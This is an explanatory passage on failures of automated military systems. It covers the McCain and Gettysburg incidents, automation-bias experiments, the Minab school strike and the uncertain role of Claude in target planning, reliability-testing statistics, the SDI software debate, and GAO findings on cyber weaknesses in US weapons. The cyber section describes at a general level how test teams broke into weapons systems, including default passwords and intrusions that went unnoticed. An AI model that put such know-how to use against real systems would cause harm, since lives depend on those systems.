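Mode confusion can be deadly even when no weapon is involved. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned sharply into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, its captain had put the steering system into backup mode. That mode allowed crew at different stations to take over the steering, and the sailors lost track of which station controlled the thrust of each propeller. The touchscreen controls gave them less tactile feedback than a mechanical throttle would have.

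According to *Machine Failing*, the captain had become used to backup mode partly because he couldn't understand some of the automatic functions, but backup mode removed built-in safeguards. The crew was tired and poorly trained on the system, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the touchscreen design had also made their errors more likely. The Navy decided to add physical throttles.

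### The Gettysburg and its failing IFF

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired two missiles at US Navy fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to the Marine Corps Times, which drew on the Navy's investigation. All the aircrew survived.

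Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group, and the crew of the Gettysburg mistook the jets for more missiles. Link 16, a radio network that friendly forces use to share positions and tracks, should have helped prevent this, but it had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should also have helped, but it malfunctioned. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors describe old replies staying on the screen, military replies not appearing, and the system failing to match replies with shared radar tracks. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift took over while the jets were returning and did not know about the malfunction. Its members saw the jets as "unknown". Investigators wrote of an "expectation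 and false belief" that both systems were working.

That belief affects how a crew interprets a missing reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four friendly jets are returning for every enemy missile, and that working IFF gets an answer from 98 per cent of the jets. If a contact doesn't answer, the chance that it is a missile is about 93 per cent. If a fault is losing half of the friendly replies, the chance is only one in three. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident that the contact is a missile.

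The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and a lack of cohesion in the group. Its paragraph on the Gettysburg does not mention Link 16 or IFF.

The evidence for the human failings is good. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The crew should have recognized from several pieces of information that the jets were friendly. The battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

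But the same investigation also describes equipment problems that would have made the job hard even for a much better crew. According to one account in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing, and the group's radar aircraft was having problems with its radar.

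A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not confined to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and begun 15 training initiatives, so its repairs have addressed equipment and operators more evenly than its summary did.

Working IFF would probably have saved the jet even with this crew. A crew that knew about the fault might also have saved it by relying on other evidence. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire wrong, but concluded that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it. More training is a poor substitute for a display that shows how old an IFF reply is or warns that replies have stopped arriving, because sailors can't allow for a fault they don't know about, and word of it may not reach the next shift.

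### Experiments on automation bias

It is hard to tell from an accident how much a machine's advice influenced somebody, but experiments can compare people with and without an automated aid. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a computer task that resembled flying. Some had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted the aid.

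In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had participants choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target, with help from software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more when the software was more reliable. Participants had more reason to trust the more reliable software and were therefore less prepared for its mistakes.

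Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after getting advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice, while people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore lead operators to trust it more without improving their judgement.

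These experiments show that people can overlook good evidence when a machine's answer is easier to use, even without the noise and fear of combat. None of them tested a trained crew under fire, so their percentages do not measure how often a warship's crew would err.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, the Air Force Times reported. A preliminary US military inquiry found US forces responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). People selected the target, so the weapon was not autonomous under the US definition, but software helped them plan the strikes.

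The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but by 2016 a wall separated them. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and planners used seven-year-old imagery.

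The planning software was the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It can cut planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it helps officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets. The public evidence does not show whether Claude played any part in the school strike.

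Accounts of the cause also conflict. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. A Bloomberg investigation in September cited officials involved in an unreleased Department of Defense review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of that investigation, mentions only AI in its headline.

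Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

Official findings could settle some of this, but the Department of Defense has not published them. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN reported that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). By October the department planned to withhold its report until after the November elections,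 according to Common Dreams (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Newsweek reported that it was still unreleased on 26 November (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026).

The old database entry could have misled planners without any AI. Semafor notes that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) recounts that, according to CNN's sources, the target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, officials did have reason to doubt the target, and the failure was partly the reverse of automation bias, because they disregarded a machine's correct warning.

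AI may still have contributed by increasing the pace. One team checking 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, and ten teams splitting the work would have about 14 minutes for each. These figures are only illustrative, since planners can review targets before a war begins. The earlier reviews of the building also missed the school, so more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to get a new photograph or find the analyst's note.

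### When a person can catch the error

A person can correct the software only by using information it lacks or evidence it failed to take into account. Suppose the software proposes a wrong target once in 100 attacks, and a reviewer with newer images catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. Then one attack in 1,000 has the wrong target. If the reviewer sees only the outdated photograph that caused the software's mistake, the figure stays close to one in 100, however careful the reviewer is. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with separately written programs, which failed together when they shared a weakness.

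The person must also know when the equipment is failing. The Gettysburg's crew had other clues, but no reason to look for them while they thought IFF was working. The person also needs enough time to look. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on a console within reach, but the captain was also fighting gunboats, and the adviser responsible for checking the altitude did not check it.

Better software makes it harder, in one respect, for operators to catch its mistakes. An operator who sees a mistake every hour learns to check the software's recommendations. If mistakes come two years apart, the operator may have approved thousands of correct recommendations in between and have no recent practice at refusing one, though the rarer error can still kill as many people.

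Hesitation is most dangerous in missile defence, because the missile may arrive while the crew is still checking. Human approval is therefore least effective as a safeguard in missile defence, which is also where the pressure to automate is strongest.

A strike on a fixed building is much easier to delay. The planners of the Minab strike could have asked for a current image before the launch. According to CNN, their software warned them to check and they carried on. Software that blocked any target with an out-of-date check would have forced somebody to review it, but that would have helped only if the reviewer had looked at a new image instead of just renewing the date.

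## What testing can show and what it misses

An army must know how often a weapon's software fails before it can decide how closely people need to watch the weapon. The most direct way to find out is to use the weapon many times and count the failures. This exposes common faults quickly, but showing that failures are rare takes many more trials.

### How many trials are enough

The army could test its loitering munition on a range with launcher trucks, buses and tractors, counting a trial as a failure if the munition attacks anything other than a launcher. If the probability of failure in one trial is *p*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A munition that fails on average once in 100 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 trials, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that a munition fails less often than that.

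To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, the army needs so many trials that a munition with failure probability *p* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's failure probability is no more than 1 in 100, an army needs 299 trials without a failure. This number is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or −2.996 / −0.01005, which equals 298.1 and is rounded up.

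| Failure probability to rule out | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials, but every tenfold reduction in the failure probability takes about ten times as many. If each trial destroys a munition that costs $50,000, an army spends $15 million to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 and $1.5 billion to rule out 1 in 10,000. It may still want the lower rate, because if it launched 10,000 munitions in a war, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean about 100 wrong attacks.

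Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a munition that fails once in 100 uses would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that the munition has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. A ministry that tested 20 designs with that failure rate would approve about one of them on average.

The table also assumes no failures. If the army decides beforehand to tolerate one, it needs 473 trials instead of 299. If it decides only after seeing the failure, it will approve bad munitions more often than the 5 per cent it claims.

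### Where weapons break the assumptions

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those of the war, the software stays the same and the testers notice every failure.

Weapons trials are often not independent. An army that launches 15 groups of 20 munitions may count 300 trials, but the munitions in each group share the same software, light and weather, so if one fails, the rest probably will too. In the worst case, the army has only 15 independent trials. If all 15 pass without a failure, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that failures affect fewer than about 18 per cent of missions.

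Test conditions are even harder to get right. A munition that misidentifies buses on wet roads can pass any number of trials in a desert. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An enemy can also make a rare failure common by recreating its cause.

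Whether a test exposes an error can depend on how long the system runs. A thousand one-hour trials would probably not have exposed the Patriot clock error at Dhahran, which grew with every hour of running.

Software changes often. If engineers repair a fault after trial 250, they have changed the program and strictly need another 299 clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can give confidence in a repair only if the program is run for a long time afterwards. A team that flies ten trials a day needs a month to complete 299, so if it retrains the recogniser every week, it will never finish testing any version.

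Testers can also miss failures. On a range they know which vehicle is which, but they may count a hit on a launcher as a success when the recogniser was responding to the bare earth underneath. If they notice only half of all failures, 299 trials with no recorded failures can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 50, but not 1 in 100. They would notice even fewer failures in combat. For example, nobody watched the attacks by Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, so any mistakes could not have been counted.

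### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft designers often aim for failure rates far below anything in the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, which is more than a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

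Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by using reliability growth models. With these, they test a program until it fails, repair it, test it again, and extrapolate from how quickly the failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program from an earlier experiment. After programmers had removed six faults, it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. According to the model, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For a system that handled one input a minute, finding the last necessary fault would still take 42 years even if tests ran a thousand times faster than real use.

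Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini reported that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command-and-control system, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

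Voting among separately written programs doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show by testing that the programs fail independently when failures are this rare. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli noted that the true figure could be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

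A loitering munition does not need to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because simple, conservative designs may protect their users less well from the enemy. A munition also makes only a few attack decisions per mission, whereas a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second. Testing can therefore demonstrate a failure rate as low as 1 in 100 engagements, or even 1 in 1,000.

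The recogniser inside the munition must meet a much stricter error limit, because it encounters so many harmless objects for every real target. In the earlier example with one target per 1,000 objects, it could wrongly flag only about six in every million harmless objects. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require testing it on about 500,000 harmless vehicles without a single false alarm. Recorded video can supply the pictures cheaply, but 10,000 frames of the same bus are closer to one independent trial than to 10,000.

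### What earlier evidence can add

The decision to approve a weapon draws on more than test results. Engineers also know who wrote the software, how the previous version performed and how simple the design is. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much this kind of knowledge can add. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives.

Under their formula, if an observer starts with no useful knowledge and a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

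Earlier evidence can be counted as additional failure-free hours. If the previous version's record is worth 4,000 such hours and the new version has run for 1,000 without failure, the observer can give it an even chance of running another 5,000 without failure. The 4,000 is hard to justify, because even if the new version differs from the old one in only a single line, that line may contain a fault. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

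A contractor's record adds only limited confidence. If its last eight products all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth will too. A mathematical proof can add a different kind of confidence, but it applies only to a formal description, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these sources supports somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but still far weaker ones than the most critical systems require. A thousand hours of testing can justify even odds of a million hours without failure only if the tester was already almost that confident before the test began.

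Computers have since become fast enough to simulate tests on a scale that was impractical in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stood by its main message. They wrote that with so many simulated tests, the weak point becomes the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct. They also rejected a view others had attributed to them, that a fixed number marks the limit of what anyone can show.

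Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This seems right for autonomous weapons, because an army that can't show a failure rate of one in a million can still find out whether the rate is one in 20.

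### Parnas and the missile shield

The computer scientist David Parnas made the best-known argument that testing could not make a weapon's software trustworthy. In 1983 President Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which would have used a network of computers to link sensors and weapons, track incoming missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to the warheads.

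Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and sat on the programme's own computing panel. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight essays, later published as Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. His argument did not depend on politics, or on programmers being careless:

- The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of the attack.
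- The attack would knock out parts of the network, and nobody could predict which.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
- The war would be too short for anyone to repair the software.
- The computers would have to meet strict deadlines without the programmers knowing the greatest workload in advance.
- The system would be larger than any before it, and different teams would keep changing its parts.

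A missile shield would have to work the first time, but Parnas knew how much military software depended on repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

Supporters replied that a better design would make the problem manageable. The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, argued in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) for designing the system's overall structure and its battle-management software together. At a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year, panel member Chuck Seitz recommended a hierarchy of separate modules, which engineers could build and test one at a time. The panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, mentioned the space shuttle as a system whose large, complex software worked. Parnas answered that a president can't ask the Soviet Union to postpone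 a war the way NASA can postpone a launch.

The computer scientist John McCarthy drafted another reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), which maintained that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, but a verified program will still shoot at the wrong objects if its requirements describe the wrong decoys.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, warned that the missile-defence software might fail the first and only time anyone used it, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* countered that a decentralised system would need simpler software. Smaller parts are easier to test, but they can still interfere with each other, as the Patriot radars did when they produced ghost tracks.

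*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a teaching guide to the SDI debate, summarized one side as saying that nobody could test the system and the other as replying that engineers could build it. Bowyer judged Parnas's technical argument essentially correct. The guide also compared SDI with chess programs, telephone exchanges, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. Only SDI had all six of the properties the guide considered that make software hard to design and test, such as an intelligent opponent and sensors working in uncontrolled conditions.

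Most of Parnas's points about SDI also apply to a loitering munition, but its owner can usually choose when to launch, and can wait for better weather or a software repair. The munition can also break off an attack when something looks wrong, which a missile shield can't safely do. An army can use cheap drones thousands of times in a long war and correct the software between attacks. Parnas's points about a single use and no time for repairs therefore don't apply to most drones, although early failures can still harm people nearby before programmers correct the software.

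His point about unknown targets applies fully, because an enemy can paint a truck or build a decoy faster than engineers can retest a target-recognition system. The argument about first use applies best to naval and missile defences, which may wait years for their first large attack and then have minutes to respond. It would also apply to a large group of drones that share targets, if an army stored them until the first day of a war. Patriot was a partial exception, because operational tests had shown before the 2003 war that it misclassified aircraft.

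### Simulation, designed experiments and trials with troops

A simulation feeds the weapon's software computed data instead of readings from real sensors. Engineers can run 30,000 engagements overnight without using a munition, and include scenes they could never stage, such as children running towards the target. They can also replay a failure exactly and see which line of code or image caused it.

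But a simulation includes only the conditions its developers modelled. If nobody has modelled sunlight on a wet road, the munition will pass all 30,000 engagements and still attack buses in the rain. The trial formula's result may then be wrong for the real world, even though it is correct for the simulation.

Engineers therefore have to test the simulation too. They check that its program does what its designers intended, then compare its predictions with live trials. The comparison is most useful if they write down the predictions beforehand and choose difficult conditions, such as the longest range or the worst light. If they adjust the simulation because its predictions were wrong, they need new live trials to test it, because they already know the results of the old ones. An official then accredits the simulation, which means approving it for a stated purpose.

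A few live trials can't validate a simulation very precisely. If a simulation predicts a 95 per cent success rate and the munition succeeds in 19 of 20 live trials, the true rate could still be as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A million more simulated trials would not narrow this range, because they would all repeat any mistake in the simulation.

Testers can learn more from the live trials by using designed experiments. The army might care about five conditions, each with two settings: high or low sun, a wet or dry road, a near or distant target, an open or wooded area, and a moving or parked vehicle. If each trial changes only one of the easy settings, testers will never combine low sun with a wet road. Testing every combination would take 32 trials. A well-chosen half of them takes 16 and includes every pair of settings, such as low sun and a wet road, four times. Testers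 can still miss a failure that needs all five conditions together, and 16 trials are far too few to measure how often a rare failure happens.

In operational testing, ordinary users test the complete weapon under conditions as close to combat as possible. This can reveal problems that engineers miss because they know the system too well, such as a confusing display or a radio network that keeps dropping out. Operational testing is expensive, and safety rules limit how realistic it can be. For example, testers can't fly airliners near a ship to see whether it shoots one down.

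In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these trials and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, rated 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. The shortcomings included unrealistic conditions on test ranges, poor simulations, and tested systems that differed from those the forces received. The office rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations. It also wrote that recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against.

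DOT&E had enough evidence to judge whether 11 systems could do their jobs in combat, and found that four (36 per cent) could. Over the previous nine years the share was 53 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, because if each system had a 53 per cent chance of passing, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one time in five. It may matter more that DOT&E had too little data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 system evaluations.

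### Aegis after the Gettysburg

Aegis, the combat system aboard both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, shows how long this can take. In March 2025, three months after the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, the Navy tested one version of it aboard another cruiser, the Chosin. Tracking exercises exposed problems with Aegis and with a network ships use to share radar data, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. Faults in the ship's hull, machinery and electrical equipment then cut the test period short.

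Testing continued to raise concerns about the stability of the software in Aegis's display system and main radar. DOT&E had too little data to judge the effectiveness of the Baseline 9 series as a whole, though it had sent the Navy a classified early assessment of one version. It found that version unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability.

The Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with the newest version, Baseline 10, in June 2023. It expects to finish operational testing in fiscal 2028 and plans to accredit the simulation for this version in 2028. If the schedule holds, the ship will have carried the software for more than four years before the main evaluation appears.

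This doesn't mean Aegis is dangerous in normal use, and the classified reports may contain more evidence. But the Navy keeps releasing new versions while it tests the old ones. The Baseline 9 programme alone plans six deliveries within its current series, each with changes to software, hardware or both. Results from one version are useful evidence about the next but, as with the 4,000 borrowed hours, it is hard to say how useful.

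### Fewer testers, faster deliveries

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop duplicate work and work the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land-warfare group's posts fell from 19 to four, then rose to five. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

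Part of that second fall comes from a change in how programmes are counted. DOT&E merged some entries on its list, and it stopped overseeing operational tests of some programmes while still overseeing tests of how they survive or inflict damage. Even with the shorter list, the January staffing left nearly four programmes for every civilian post, up from about three before the cuts.

The case for speed is serious. Contractors, developers and operational testers may run similar trials one after another, and DOT&E itself wants to combine them and collect realistic data earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. Delay can also make a weapon less effective in war. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average time for major programmes to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. A recogniser that passed thorough tests against the vehicles an enemy used 12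 years ago could be useless against the ones it uses now.

Independent evaluation does more than duplicate the developer's own tests, because a programme manager who has promised a delivery date has a reason to accept weak evidence. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

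Some staff feared that the armed services would use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid certain tests. These warnings came from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that testers had missed. Such a weapon would be hard to identify so soon, since an undocumented shortcoming may first appear in combat.

The July audit gives some reason to take the warnings seriously. Of 40 programmes that entered the faster route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology. Few of the programmes GAO reviewed were testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment, or a complete physical prototype linked to a digital model of the system. Most took user feedback, and more were adopting modern software methods, which usually means smaller, more frequent releases.

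Frequent releases can get fixes to users sooner, but they also require more testing. A programme that releases new software every three months and wants 299 failure-free trials of each version needs nearly 1,200 trials a year. Computers can run many of them, but someone outside the programme still has to decide whether the trials were realistic and what counted as a failure.

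## Cyber-attack, jamming and false signals

An army can learn from test results how often a weapon fails by chance, but not how hard it would be for an enemy to make it fail.

### Ways into a weapon

A weapon's attack surface is all the points where an adversary can send data to it or change it. For the loitering munition, many of these points are on the ground. A technician connects a laptop to the munition before launch, a planner draws the search area on an office computer, and an outside company wrote the camera's software years ago.

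| Entry point | What an attacker could change | How that could kill people |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Commands and video, or whether they arrive at all | The operator loses control, or the abort command never reaches the munition |
| Satellite navigation | The munition's estimate of its own position | It searches a village while its software places it over a depot |
| Maintenance equipment | Settings and mission data on every munition the equipment touches | A lowered confidence threshold lets munitions attack buses |
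| Software updates | The program itself, across the whole fleet | The abort function stops working, and nobody notices before combat |
| Suppliers' components | Chips and code that the army bought and can't fully inspect | The computer halts or misbehaves during the final dive |
| Connected networks | Target coordinates, positions of friendly troops, IFF codes | A munition in perfect order attacks the wrong building |

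A false entry in a target database may be the hardest of these attacks to notice, because every part of the munition works normally. The planners of the Minab strike used outdated information about a school. No attacker was involved, but an intruder could produce the same result by planting false information.

Even an intruder who only reads data can endanger bystanders. If the enemy learns where the munition will search, they can drive their launchers out of the area, leaving only civilian traffic. With no real targets left, anything the recogniser flags is a mistake.

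GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit for the US Senate, describes routes for cyber-attack that programme staff had overlooked. Several officials thought their weapons were relatively secure because they typically had no direct internet connection. But radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside, and a USB stick or compact disc can carry harmful files to a computer that has no network connection. Some weapons connect to other equipment, such as electrical systems, that may itself be on the internet. Many also contain commercial or free software, along with any flaws in it.

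### What test teams did to US weapons

For the 2018 audit, GAO staff read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected US weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed testers and officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine major weapons programmes. The test reports are better evidence than the interviews because they record what testers did to a system rather than what its managers believed about it. GAO did not name the weapons. It chose the nine programmes for variety, so findings from them can't be used to estimate a percentage for all US weapons. Developers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service.

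Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that threatened the weapon's mission. A two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On several weapons nobody had changed the default passwords of bought-in software, so the testers looked them up online. One team made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue, as on an arcade machine. Another took over the operators' terminals and could see whatever the operators saw.

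A testing official told GAO that the nine seconds it took to get the password meant little, since a determined enemy could spend months on one. That is a fair objection to measuring security by that time, but it does not show that the password was strong.

Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access, such as someone touring a ship. Other weapons had sensible protections that were set up badly. On one system, ordinary users had limited rights, but its computers exchanged data without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

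The crews often did not know anything was wrong. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately noisy. When testers forced a system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so people had stopped looking at it. A crew under cyber-attack would be in much the same position as the Gettysburg's crew was with its faulty IFF, except that an opponent would be trying to hide the fault.

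Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. In one test, the team took control of the system by using weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment. The programme had corrected only one of those 20 weaknesses. Officials had a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error.

Some programme officials disputed the results, saying that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have, and that a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to point out the weak spots. Testers and NSA officials answered that the extra access makes up for a test team having less time and money than an enemy. The extra access does make a test poor evidence of how quickly an enemy would get in, but the flaws it finds are real. Some of them, such as default passwords, can be exploited without design documents.

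The tests probably understated how vulnerable the weapons were. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They generally left out the industrial controllers that run equipment such as a ship's engines, and they did not look for counterfeit parts. One weapon depended on its contractor's network, which the team was not allowed to attack.

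This evidence does not show how easily an attacker could turn a weapon on the wrong people. The programmes GAO covers include radios and satellites as well as aircraft and ships, and no team in the published examples fired a weapon or changed its target.

### Repairs since 2018

Many of these weapons were insecure because nobody had required them to be secure. Officials told GAO that many weapons then in use or development had begun without any high-level cybersecurity requirement. Before about 2014, some programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity tests altogether, reasoning that testers should not judge them against a requirement they didn't have. From 2015 the Department of Defense's main requirements manual called for weapons that could keep working under cyber-attack, and from 2017 its purchasing rules made cybersecurity a requirement for every programme.

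A US Department of Defense rule doesn't bind a contractor until it appears in a contract. The department's own guidance states that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that three of the five programmes it examined had awarded their contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Some contracts gained vague requirements later. Others did not say how the government would check the work or on what grounds it could reject it. The report also found progress, including more testing during development.

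At the time, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing such contracts. GAO recommended that the others produce some, and the Army did so in March 2022. The Navy updated its purchasing rules a month later but did not cover contracts. In May 2026, Navy officials expected to finish the guidance for both the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, about seven and a half years after the recommendation.

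In its July 2026 assessment of major weapons, GAO reported that an upgrade to the F-22 fighter's sensors had not yet undergone penetration tests, although the Air Force was already buying hardware for 30 sets and hoped to start low-rate production by September. Tests of a new hypersonic missile, HACM, were under way and had not led to any change in its design or software. That could mean the missile is well protected or that the harder tests are still to come. In the introduction to its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E says it wants testers involved earlier so that they find cyber vulnerabilities while these are cheap to fix, but it has far fewer staff for this than it had before the cuts of 2025.

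Older weapons are a bigger problem, because adding security to a finished design is difficult and expensive. Repairs can also be slow to arrive. Staff on one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. The testing is important because a faulty patch can bring down an aircraft. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular bases, so they may operate for long periods with flaws that their owners, and possibly their enemies, already know about.

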